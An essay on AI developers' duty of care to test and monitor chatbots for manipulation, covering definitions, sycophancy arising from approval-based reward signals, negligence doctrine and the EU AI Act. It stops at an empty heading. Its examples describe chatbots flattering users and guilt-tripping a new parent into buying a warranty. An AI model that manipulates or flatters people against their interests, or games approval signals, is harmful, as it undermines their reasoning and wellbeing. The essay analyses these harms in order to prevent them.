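# What Due Care Requires of AI Developers in Testing and Monitoring for Manipulation

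## What counts as manipulation by an AI system

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning rather than giving the person reasons. Software can manipulate people much as other people do, through flattery, guilt, fear or slanted information. The software at issue here is mostly chatbots, which run on large language models trained on very large amounts of text to write their own replies. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had started to ask its chatbot, ChatGPT, for deeply personal advice, a use the company had not focused on.

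A company can build a manipulative chatbot without intending to. Training raises a model's scores on measures such as user approval, and flattery or pressure sometimes scores better than an honest answer. The developer can look for the problem in the training scores, in tests of the finished model, in trials with people who are easy to influence or hurt, and in records of real use. How much of this a reasonably careful developer must do is an ethical and legal question, and the answer depends partly on what counts as manipulation.

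### Manipulation and other kinds of influence

Suppose a shop runs a chatbot, and a customer who is buying a washing machine asks it whether to add an extended warranty. The chatbot could influence the customer in several ways:

- Rational persuasion: influence by relevant facts and arguments that the person can examine and reject. The chatbot gives the price of the warranty, the usual cost of a repair and the share of machines that break down.
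- Deception: deliberately causing a false belief. The chatbot triples the breakdown rate.
- Coercion: restricting a person's options by force or threat. The chatbot holds back a refund that the shop already owes until the customer takes the warranty.
- Nudging: changing how a choice is laid out while leaving every option open. The chatbot lists "with warranty" first.
- Manipulation: the customer has mentioned a new baby, and the chatbot replies that a good parent would not take chances with a newborn's clean clothes.

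The last reply contains no false statement and closes off no option, but it relies on guilt where it should give reasons. These distinctions follow a Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The study counts deception as a special case of manipulation and uses "persuasion" on its own for any attempt to change a belief or behaviour, so the relevant contrast is between manipulation and *rational* persuasion.

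Nudges are the best-known borderline case. Patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate, and philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who exploits this manipulates them. Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to present the figure one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) replies that everyone in a crowded subway car will bump into someone, but that does not entitle a man to shove a rival for a job out of the door. The same reply applies to chatbots. Every answer has some order and tone, but that does not justify choosing them for their power to sway the reader.

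Appealing to emotion does not by itself make influence manipulative either. Few people would call graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body manipulative. A guilt trip can be manipulative without literally bypassing reasoning, since its target may deliberate at length but badly. The definition above includes the words "or weakening" to cover such cases, but it is still rough. According to the encyclopedia, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks a rough definition is enough for a legal right against manipulation, provided it picks out the forms that regulators should deal with. A developer deciding what to test for is in much the same position.

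Many writers add that manipulation must be hidden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a common expert definition on which the target lacks "full awareness or understanding", and *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) looks for a concealed aim, such as keeping a subscriber, behind a stated one, such as helping. The philosopher Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is often hidden but need not be. One of his examples, taken from Anne Barnhill, is a father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. She cancels the trip, though she may see exactly what he is doing. Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, a target who spots the trick has not been manipulated, so whether someone has acted manipulatively depends on how alert the target was. A shop's chatbot would then no longer count as manipulative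 if the shop printed "this assistant is here to sell" above the chat, even if the line about the newborn still worked on customers.

### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong in the manipulative method itself, and on their view it is present in every case of manipulation. Outcome harm is the damage done when the method changes a person's beliefs or behaviour against their interests. If a chatbot tries to guilt a customer into buying a warranty, and the customer sees through it and declines, the customer has lost no money, but the chatbot has still treated them badly. Manipulation that succeeds may also do no outcome harm. A customer who buys the warranty out of guilt and later gets an expensive repair free has suffered only process harm.

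Philosophers usually hold that the process harm is *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. If a friend manipulates a woman out of going back to an abusive partner, the friend may have acted rightly on balance, but an honest way of stopping her would still have been better. Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because he counts a good deal of everyday tact as manipulation, such as quietly soothing someone's insecurities at a party. The dispute matters less for commercial chatbots than for friends and hosts, because guilt-tripping a customer into buying a warranty is neither a rescue nor an act of tact.

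Distinguishing process harm from outcome harm is useful before release, when a developer can examine what a model writes but most of its effects on people's lives have not yet happened. The developer can therefore check for process harm earlier than for outcome harm. The DeepMind team measured the two separately.

### How training can produce manipulation that nobody asked for

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, they train a model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, well. The resulting model can continue almost any text, courteous or vicious, but has no consistent way of answering questions. In fine-tuning, the developers train the model to imitate examples of good answers, written by people or generated by existing models.

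In reinforcement learning, the model then writes answers to a prompt, software rates them, and an update makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely and answers like the lower-rated ones less likely. The ratings come from reward signals, which are scores the model is trained to raise. OpenAI says its own signals are based on, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Some signals come directly from users, such as a click on a thumbs-up button. Others come from a reward model, a second model trained on people's rankings to predict which answers they would prefer.

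If flattering answers get more approval than candid ones, this loop strengthens flattery without any engineer writing an instruction to flatter. The relative weight of the signals matters, but training can favour flattery even when accuracy has more than twice the weight of approval. Suppose the total reward is 0.7 times an accuracy score plus 0.3 times an approval score. Flattery that raises approval by 0.5 and lowers accuracy by 0.1 changes the total by 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.1 = +0.08. OpenAI has said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, from a course on training with human feedback, offers the intuition that reinforcement learning tends to improve whichever objective is easiest to move, so a minor signal can come to dominate. Approval may often be easier to raise than accuracy.

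If a system is trained to maximise minutes of conversation or completed sales instead of approval, training will favour whatever keeps people talking or sells to them. That may be a useful answer, but it may also be a reproachful goodbye that makes a lonely user stay, or the line about the newborn. In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) sees a particular danger where the two sides want different things, as when a chatbot is meant to maximise a company's profit and the user wants emotional support.

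Website design produced the same effect before chatbots did. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) describes tools that show different versions of a page to different visitors and automatically adopt the one that performs best. Such a tool may adopt a design that makes a subscription tiresome to cancel, even though the site's owner asked only for better results.

### Sycophancy, the part that developers find easiest to test

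AI researchers call approval-seeking sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when doing so goes against the facts or the user's interests. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the popular definition to Sharma and colleagues, who described a tendency to match the user's beliefs at the expense of truth. OpenAI's description of its own sycophantic model in 2025 was broader and included validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

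Friendliness alone is not manipulation. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic only if the user has given a cue, such as a belief or a hope, and the reply moves towards that cue in a way that makes the reply epistemically worse, for instance by dropping a correction or overstating certainty. By this test, a chatbot is not sycophantic when it comforts a grieving user or changes its answer because the user has produced better evidence. It is sycophantic when it praises a business plan but does not mention a gap in the plan's finances, even if every sentence in the reply is true.

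Sycophancy and manipulation overlap, but they are not the same. A model that abandons a correct sum because the user asked "Are you sure?" has advised the user poorly, but it has not necessarily steered them anywhere. A chatbot that frightens a customer into a purchase manipulates them without agreeing with anything they said. The two overlap when a model uses flattery to get something from the user, such as a high rating, another hour of chat or a decision.

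Developers often test for sycophancy, largely because the test is simple. A tester asks the model a question with a known answer, asks it again with a remark that the user believes something else, and checks whether the answer changes. This requires no human subjects and no theory of the model's goals. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes this design as typical of work on "substantive" sycophancy, in which the model's judgment shifts. "Social" sycophancy, such as excessive praise or silent acceptance of a user's framing, is harder to score because the tester must first decide how much warmth the situation deserved. Studies also differ in what they count as sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists some that look for agreement with false claims and others that look for support in personal quarrels, support for political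 views or failure to question how a user frames a problem. A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence about the others, and hardly any evidence about whether the model manipulates users through guilt, fear or pressure.

### Manipulation without a manipulator's intent

Many definitions of manipulation assume that someone intends it. One influential account treats it as trickery, an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Akbulut and colleagues likewise write of "deliberately" getting round a person's capacity to reason. These definitions fit a fraudster who has a chatbot write messages posing as a child in distress, but they fit the warranty chatbot badly. Its developers wanted sales and never thought about guilt, and it is doubtful whether the program has intentions at all. If manipulation requires intent, nobody manipulated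 the new parent, although the same sentence from a salesman would be a clear case of manipulation.

Some researchers keep the requirement and define intent by behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) sets out a test from Ward and colleagues, under which an agent intends an outcome if some other course of action would have suited it just as well had the outcome been certain to happen anyway. Suppose the parent will feel guilty whatever the chatbot writes. If the chatbot would then have no preference for the line about the newborn over a plain answer, it intended the guilt. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) similarly uses intent to pick out systems that reliably act on an incentive to manipulate, and says that designers remain responsible for safety however the system is described. It also acknowledges that some of these criteria are hard to establish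 without access to the agent's utility, meaning what the agent is actually maximising.

Klenk drops the requirement of an intention to trick or harm. On the account in *(Online) Manipulation*, an influencer manipulates a person if and only if

- the influencer aims for the person to do, think or feel something by some method, and
- the influencer disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

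Manipulation is thus influence that is careless about revealing reasons to the person influenced. Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) replaces "careless" with "indifferent", because a manipulator may plan everything else with great care. The manipulator's aim need not be conscious, or even mental. Klenk counts a video site's "watch next" feature as manipulative because its function is to keep people watching, and showing them reasons to watch plays no part in how it selects videos. The account also leaves room for emotion. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls a method reason-revealing if it helps people to act on their reasons because they recognise them, and a picture or a display of feeling can do that. Selling need not be manipulative either. A marketer can put up a poster about the real benefits of a medicine without manipulating passers-by, even if the marketer does not care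 about their lives.

Surprisingly, Klenk's account counts a politician as a manipulator if he gives voters good arguments only because arguments happen to win votes. By the definition at the head of this section, those voters were rationally persuaded, since they could examine the arguments and reject them. The two disagree because that definition concerns how an influence works on the person, while Klenk's concerns why the influencer chose it. Both are useful to a developer, who can look for the effect on the person in a model's replies and in the people who read them, and for the explanation of the choice largely in what the reward signals favoured during training.

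Klenk admits two weaknesses in the account. First, it is unclear how to tell in practice whether indifference explains a reply, though one could compare it with the reply the system would have given if its aim had been to reveal reasons. Second, the account may be too broad. A model that merely predicts text does not aim to reveal reasons to anyone, so all generative AI might count as manipulative. This second worry is somewhat weaker for models trained with reinforcement learning. Rewarding a model only for accurate and relevant explanations shapes it, in the functional sense, towards revealing reasons, whereas rewarding it when customers pay does not. Whether a given chatbot counts as manipulative therefore depends in good part on choices its developer made.

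Carelessness in Klenk's sense is a feature of the influence. It differs from negligence, which is a developer's failure to take reasonable precautions against harm to others. A developer might take every reasonable precaution and still release a chatbot that sometimes manipulates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proposal that would merge the two, on which an algorithm is manipulative when and because its designer took too little care to prevent it. But the parent who bought the warranty out of guilt was treated the same way whether or not the engineers were careful, so it seems better to ask separately whether the system manipulated and whether anyone is to blame. The philosopher Marcia Baron has described a human manipulator who aims to get others to do something and is reckless about how. A company that sets a sales target and lets training find the means may resemble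 that person, or it may have looked carefully for manipulation and missed it. If the system itself has no culpable intent, we still need to ask what its developer owed the people it influenced.

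## What due care means when nobody intends the harm

Due care consists of the precautions that a reasonable developer would take against foreseeable harm to others. A developer can fall short of it without wishing anyone ill. Lawyers and philosophers describe such failures in these terms:

- Negligence: failure to take due care, whether or not the developer noticed the risk.
- Recklessness: going ahead while aware of a substantial and unjustified risk.
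- Culpable ignorance: not knowing something because of an earlier blameworthy failure to find out.

The terms overlap. A reckless developer is normally negligent too, and culpable ignorance often explains how a developer came to be negligent.

### What the developer knew

Consider again the company whose warranty chatbot, trained to complete sales, learned to guilt-trip new parents.

If nobody at the company ever thought of manipulation, the company was not reckless, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk. It was still negligent if a reasonable developer would have thought of manipulation, and by 2026 a reasonable developer would have, since OpenAI had publicly described its own sycophantic model the year before. The company's ignorance was probably culpable if its managers had ignored published research on the subject, but it may have been blameless if the company had built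 the first chatbot of this kind, before anyone had seen the problem.

Suppose instead that an engineer noticed that new parents were buying twice as many warranties as other customers, suspected that the chatbot was pressing them, and asked for an afternoon to read transcripts. A manager refused because the launch was near. The company was negligent, since the check would have taken only an afternoon, and it was to blame for not knowing what the transcripts contained. It was also reckless if the suspicion was strong enough, because a person can be aware of a substantial risk without knowing that the fault exists. A passing hunch would not be enough. Criminal lawyers call deliberately avoiding a suspected truth wilful blindness, and courts often treat it as knowledge.

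Now suppose the team read the transcripts, found the line about the newborn and released the chatbot anyway because sales were up. That is reckless, because extra warranty sales do not justify the risk. But releasing a chatbot with a known risk is not always reckless. A company that knows its medical chatbot is sometimes too reassuring may be justified in releasing it if the company has done all it reasonably can about the problem and many users would otherwise get no advice at all.

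A reckless developer can owe more than a negligent one. American courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, only against defendants who acted with malice or recklessness. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, expects that victims will be unable to prove malice or recklessness in most cases of AI harm.

### The dispute over culpable ignorance

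Philosophers disagree about whether people can be blameworthy for acting out of ignorance when they never knowingly did anything wrong. The modern debate began with Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). In one of Smith's examples, a doctor damages a premature baby's eyes by giving the baby a high concentration of oxygen. The doctor had not read a recent issue of a medical journal that warned of this danger. Smith calls the failure to read the journal a "benighting act" and the treatment an "unwitting wrongful act". The doctor is easy to blame for not reading the journal, but it is harder to say whether the doctor is also to blame for the treatment, which was a sincere attempt to help. Another doctor may have skipped the same issue and harmed no one, having no premature babies to treat. In the warranty case, the benighting act is the refusal to read transcripts, and the unwitting wrongful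 act is the release.

Michael Zimmerman, in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), and Gideon Rosen, in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), argue that blame for ignorance must go back to a knowing fault. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for the act only if they are to blame for the ignorance.
2. They are to blame for the ignorance only if it results from something earlier for which they are to blame.
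3. If they did that earlier thing without realising it was wrong, the same question arises about that ignorance.
4. So the chain of blame has to begin with something the person did while believing it to be wrong.

Rosen adds that it is very hard to tell whether someone acted against their better judgment, so we can rarely be confident that anyone is to blame. On this view, a manager who refused to release the transcripts is blameworthy if they thought "we really ought to check", but not if they sincerely thought the check pointless, unless that belief came from an earlier wrong they knowingly committed. The company that never thought of manipulation would mostly escape blame, and would do so more easily the less its staff had worried about right and wrong.

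*Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008), by William FitzPatrick, rejects the demand for a knowing fault. He argues that ignorance is culpable if the person could reasonably have been expected to take steps that would have cured it, and failed to take them through the voluntary exercise of vices such as overconfidence, laziness or dismissiveness. He was writing about ignorance of moral truths, but the test also works for ignorance of facts. A manager who dismissed the engineer out of arrogance would be culpable under it, even if the arrogance was sincere. Neil Levy replied in 2009 that it is unfair to expect an overconfident person to check, because they see no reason to. They disagree about whether a reasonable expectation depends on the reasons a person recognises or on the reasons they could have recognised.

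FitzPatrick's position is more convincing for companies than for individuals. A company can put the question of manipulation on a release checklist or pay an outsider to ask it, so it does not have to rely on someone happening to think of it. Levy's objection still counts against blaming a junior engineer who never had cause to think about guilt-tripping, but it is a weak defence for an organisation that could have hired someone to think about it.

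### Foreseeability and the duty to test

Courts hearing negligence claims mostly avoid this dispute by comparing what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done, so a sincere failure to notice a danger is no defence. Much depends on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated harm of that general kind. The developer of the warranty chatbot had to foresee that rewarding sales could teach a model to pressure customers, but it did not have to predict the particular sentence about the newborn.

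People discover some dangers only by looking for them. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied Texas law to one such danger, asbestos dust. Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation from 1936 to 1969 and died of the lung disease it gave him. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed it dissolved in the lungs. Doctors had reported asbestosis in insulation workers as early as 1934, yet in all those years no manufacturer warned the workers or tested how its products affected them.

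The court held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. They had to keep up with the science and test their own products, with research "commensurate with the dangers involved", rather than rely on others to find the dangers. By this standard, a developer that never looked for problems cannot excuse itself by saying it knew of none.

In *Borel*, the court upheld a strict liability verdict for selling a dangerous product without adequate warning. Strict liability does not depend on carelessness, so the case is not a pure negligence precedent. But the court limited the duty to warn to reasonably foreseeable dangers and equated that limit with due care in negligence cases. Extending its reasoning from insulation to chatbots is an analogy, but a fairly close one, since in both cases the maker is much better placed than the user to discover the harm.

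The history in the judgment also shows how a test can mislead. A 1945 survey of workers in Navy shipyards found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95% of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear. A 1965 study of 1,522 members of an insulation workers' union found signs of asbestosis in almost half. Testing a chatbot only in single conversations could similarly miss a dependence that builds up over months.

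### The Hand formula

The best-known account of how much precaution is enough comes from the Second Circuit's decision in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose in New York Harbor while a tug's crew was moving barges nearby. It drifted against a tanker, and the tanker's propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull. Tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The barge's attendant, or bargee, had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss.

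Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Hand offered the formula to bring the idea "into relief" and put no numbers into it. He also relied on it very little in deciding the case. He wrote that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison", but that in a crowded wartime harbour it was fair to require someone on board during the working hours of daylight. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

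Invented figures can show how the formula applies to a chatbot. A company is about to release an update that has a 10% chance of containing a manipulative fault, which would cause $100 million of harm, so the expected loss is 0.10 × $100 million = $10 million. A $2 million test would catch the fault half the time, and the company would then repair it before release. The test therefore averts 0.5 × $10 million = $5 million of expected loss. Since the test costs less than that, skipping it would be negligent.

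The company should compare the test's cost with the $5 million in harm it averts, because the test does not remove the whole $10 million risk. If the other figures stayed the same, the test would no longer be worth its cost if the probability of a fault fell below 4%, or if the test caught fewer than one fault in five. A clean result would lower the chance of a fault from 10% to about 5.3%, which may still be high enough to justify monitoring the model after release. Under the formula, a reasonable company could decline a further test that cost $3 million and caught half of the remaining faults, because it would avert only $2.5 million in harm.

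A company that has never looked for manipulation may sincerely believe that the chance of a fault is 1%. On that estimate, the $2 million test averts only $500,000 in expected harm and doesn't seem worth the cost. If courts accepted the company's own estimate, ignorance would lower the standard of care. The expert standard in *Borel* avoids this by holding the company to the estimate an informed specialist would have reached.

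### What the formula leaves out

The formula measures harm only by its size and probability. Process harm without outcome harm, such as a guilt trip that the customer sees through, therefore adds nothing to L unless someone assigns it a value. A defender of the formula can do that, but the value would have to come from a prior judgment about how wrong manipulation is, which the formula does not supply.

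The formula also does not account for who bears the harm. A fault that costs 100 million users a dollar each counts the same as one that costs fifty people $2 million each, because both total $100 million. But the fifty may be people in a mental health crisis whose lives the chatbot has helped to wreck, while the 100 million might not notice their loss. A company that skips the test also saves the cost of running it, while other people bear the risk.

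People may also have a right to decide which risks to take. The court in *Borel* held that insulation workers had such a right even if the usefulness of asbestos justified selling it. It relied on an earlier case about a polio vaccine that gave polio to roughly one in a million people who took it, in which the judges refused to treat the matter as purely statistical and required a warning. A warning is less useful against manipulation, because people need sound judgment to make use of it and manipulation weakens their judgment.

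### Why industry custom does not settle the matter

A developer might say that it tested as much as its competitors did. Hand dealt with that defence in the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before the barge case. Two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale blew up, and two of the barges sank off New Jersey. Neither tug had a radio receiver, which could have picked up a weather warning in time for the tug to take shelter.

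A suitable receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, but not all tugs carried one. Whitney's *Economics 319* reproduces the passage in which Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonably prudent, but denied that it ever sets the standard. He wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

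Hand did not need to go so far, since only some tugs had receivers and there was no settled custom. In the barge case he was more willing to defer to custom, and suggested that it might decide whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night. Custom is therefore evidence about what care requires. A chatbot company that does not measure manipulation will find it hard to call the measurement impractical if most other companies do it. Even if none of them does, each still has to explain why a cheap and useful test was not worth running.

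### Judging software that has no intentions

Many legal rules depend on a wrongdoer's intent. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that such rules could let companies escape liability by giving work to AI programs, which do not have intentions in the way humans do. They propose that courts judge AI by objective standards. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, much as the law already treats a person who knows that harm is substantially certain as having desired it. Or it could ask whether the people who designed, trained and deployed the program took reasonable care.

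In their view, a company should not owe people less care because it has replaced a human with a program. If a shop would be responsible for a salesman's methods, it should be responsible for its chatbot's. If the program does work that carries a duty of loyalty to the client, as some financial advice does, the company owes the highest standard of care.

Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes considers a defendant's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man accused of making threats understood that his messages would frighten people, because fear of punishment might otherwise silence lawful speakers. A program has no liberty to protect and does not fear punishment. The people who build it and read its output do have liberties, but Ayres and Balkin argue that the law does not usually relax its standards just because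 an audience would like to hear something.

Their own examples are defamation and copyright. In defamation cases, they ask designers to choose training data carefully, filter harmful output, test thoroughly, and keep updating the system as new problems appear. These requirements apply readily to manipulation, and a warning to users does not excuse careless design.

Careful testing is a defence if a court asks whether the company designed and tested the warranty chatbot with reasonable care, but not if the court presumes that the chatbot intended to exploit guilt and holds the company liable as it would for an employee's conduct. The reasonable-care test fits unintended manipulation better because it separates what the system did from whether anyone was at fault.

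Some lawyers would attribute intentions to AI more selectively. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) draw on experiments in which AI agents stuck to goals and developed strategies. They propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the AI a legal person.

### Negligence or strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was. Many legal scholars prefer this rule for AI. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives a qualified defence of negligence instead, partly because today's models can do so many different things. A general duty of reasonable care can cover harms that more specialised rules miss, such as those from a stolen model or from one a company uses only internally.

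His main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, although they cannot capture all the benefits they create. In the invented example of the update, $5 million of expected harm remains after the $2 million test. Under negligence, the users bear that harm because the company has taken due care, whereas under strict liability the company bears it. Suppose the update would earn the company $6 million. Under negligence, the company releases it, because its only cost is the $2 million test. Under strict liability, its costs rise to $7 million, so it cancels the update. If the update would also have brought other people $4 million of benefits, cancelling it wastes $3 million. If it would have brought them nothing, the total costs of releasing it exceed the benefits by $1 million.

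Ramakrishnan thinks developers of such versatile technology often don't collect all the benefits it creates. A company that had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a common medicine would train its model to give too little information, and patients would go without useful answers. He also argues that strict liability works badly for disasters that would bankrupt the developer. For a company worth less than $1 trillion, a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage costs the same as a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under negligence, the company still has a reason to choose the safer course, because taking care might spare it from liability altogether.

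Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, replies that courts ask only narrow questions about care. When the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to ask AI companies only whether they followed established safety practices. A court might then check that the warranty chatbot had passed the usual tests without asking whether it was reasonable to reward a model for sales. Strict liability would give the company a reason to consider that choice and to invent better tests. It would also spare courts from deciding what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

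Weil would reward wider benefits with subsidies, and would address potential bankruptcies by requiring insurance and awarding punitive damages after near misses. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy doesn't change a company's reasons for suppressing a particular kind of answer. The company still saves on damages by withholding information about doses, however large the subsidy. He argues that only a subsidy for that kind of answer would help, and he doubts that governments could run one.

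The argument from wider benefits is stronger against some precautions on manipulation than others. The public loses very little if a company trains its chatbot never to guilt-trip anyone, but it may lose a good deal if the company, to be safe, has the chatbot refuse to talk about illness or grief. Ramakrishnan is mostly concerned with total harm and benefit, partly because the largest AI risks may matter more than fairness between victim and company. Manipulation usually hurts particular people on a smaller scale, so the unfairness of leaving them to bear the remaining $5 million while the company keeps its profit matters more.

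Ramakrishnan acknowledges another weakness of negligence law, which is that American courts recognise a duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim. Ramakrishnan would let juries infer carelessness from a model's clear malfunction alone, and would extend the duty to AI conduct that would be an intentional tort (a deliberate civil wrong) or a crime if a person did it. But making a parent feel guilty about a washing machine is neither a tort nor a crime, so even the wider duty might not cover the warranty case.

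English law is unsettled too. Wong, writing in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, finds no English ruling on whether chatbot providers owe users a duty of care over careless misstatements, though he thinks the leading cases suggest they do. A Canadian tribunal did find such a duty in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), and awarded a customer about 650 Canadian dollars after the airline's chatbot gave wrong information. That ruling would be of little help here, because the warranty chatbot didn't tell the parent anything false.

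## What laws, codes and lawsuits now ask of developers

Negligence law requires reasonable care but gives developers few details, and courts usually apply it after someone has suffered harm. Legislators, regulators and companies have begun to write more specific rules in advance. As of December 2026, some of these rules cover influence over whole populations and others cover harm to individuals, mostly children and people at risk of suicide.

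### The European ban on manipulative systems

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has banned some manipulative systems outright since February 2025. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, lists the conditions in Article 5(1)(a), all of which must hold:

- A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
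- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Under the Act, a technique distorts behaviour only if it appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

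The third condition covers effects as well as objectives, so the ban may reach a company whose chatbot learned to manipulate by accident, despite the word "purposefully". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban take a similar view, and recognise that a system can pick up manipulative techniques from training on human feedback. However, under recital 29, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the Act, regulators may not presume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion came from factors outside the system that the company could not control or reasonably foresee. Foreseeability therefore matters here much as it does in negligence.

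The warranty chatbot would probably fall outside the ban because it doesn't meet the fourth condition. Guilt about a newborn may well distort a customer's decision, but a washing machine warranty rarely costs enough to count as significant harm. A chatbot that talked a suicidal user out of telling their family would meet the condition much more clearly. The ban requires actual or likely outcome harm, not just process harm.

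Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A user with a long-term mental illness may be protected as disabled, but it is less clear that a healthy person in the first weeks of grief would be.

Fines for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article does not prescribe any test for manipulation, but a company can hardly be confident that it complies if it has never checked its systems for manipulation.

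### The Code of Practice and its release rule

The Act's testing duties fall mainly on developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, and are heaviest for the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice for these developers. The European Commission (2025) describes the Code's safety chapter as concrete, state-of-the-art practices that developers can rely on to meet their duties. The Code is voluntary, and a company may comply with the law in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

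The safety chapter specifies four risks that every signatory has to assess. Three are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI, and the fourth is harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer works through roughly these steps:

1. It decides in advance, in measurable terms where possible, how much risk would be unacceptable.
2. It evaluates the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art, which may include red-teaming (deliberately trying to bring out harmful behaviour), simulations and studies with human participants. It also gathers information from real use.
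3. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It compares the estimate with its criteria, leaving a safety margin for the limits of its tests and safeguards.
5. It releases the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market.

Suppose a developer decides that a model is too dangerous if it can change the votes of 5% of the people who discuss an election with it, and tests put the figure at 4%. The model passes if the developer leaves no margin for error. But if the tests could easily be off by two percentage points, a developer that leaves a proper margin cannot release the model until it has better evidence or better safeguards. Uncertainty therefore counts against release, whereas a company applying the Hand formula to its own guesses could use uncertainty as an excuse.

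The Code's release rule also goes further than the formula. The formula lets a company go ahead once it has taken every worthwhile precaution, while the Code can still bar release if the remaining risk is too high. But each developer writes its own criteria, so a lenient developer can set them where its model will pass.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations worldwide. An American court could take the Code as evidence of what careful companies do, but under *The T. J. Hooper*, following it would not prove that a company had been careful enough.

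### One person in distress

Under the Code, harmful manipulation is the strategic use of persuasion, deception or personalised messages to distort what people believe or do, "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The definition fits a propaganda campaign or an attempt to mislead a finance minister.

The definition fits other cases badly. A man in a manic episode might talk to a chatbot for three weeks and spend his savings on an invention that it keeps praising. He is not a high-stakes decision-maker, and nobody is using the chatbot strategically. If the same thing happened to thousands of users, they would arguably make up a large population. The definition also mentions long exchanges and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, which supports that reading. But "targeting" is an odd word for flattery that harms whichever users are susceptible. Signatories must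 also look for systemic risks beyond the four, including risks to public health, so a conscientious developer could include cases like his, though a less conscientious one could leave them out and still say it had tested for harmful manipulation.

The definition affects which tests a company runs. A team worried about elections might measure how far a model shifts average opinion among 10,000 participants. If the model gave ten of them a dangerous delusion and left the rest unaffected, the average would barely change.

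European law thus protects the man in the manic episode through Article 5, which applies even when only one person is affected but requires no tests. The testing requirements come from the rules on general-purpose models, where the Code's definition mostly concerns populations.

### How far Europe enforces its rules

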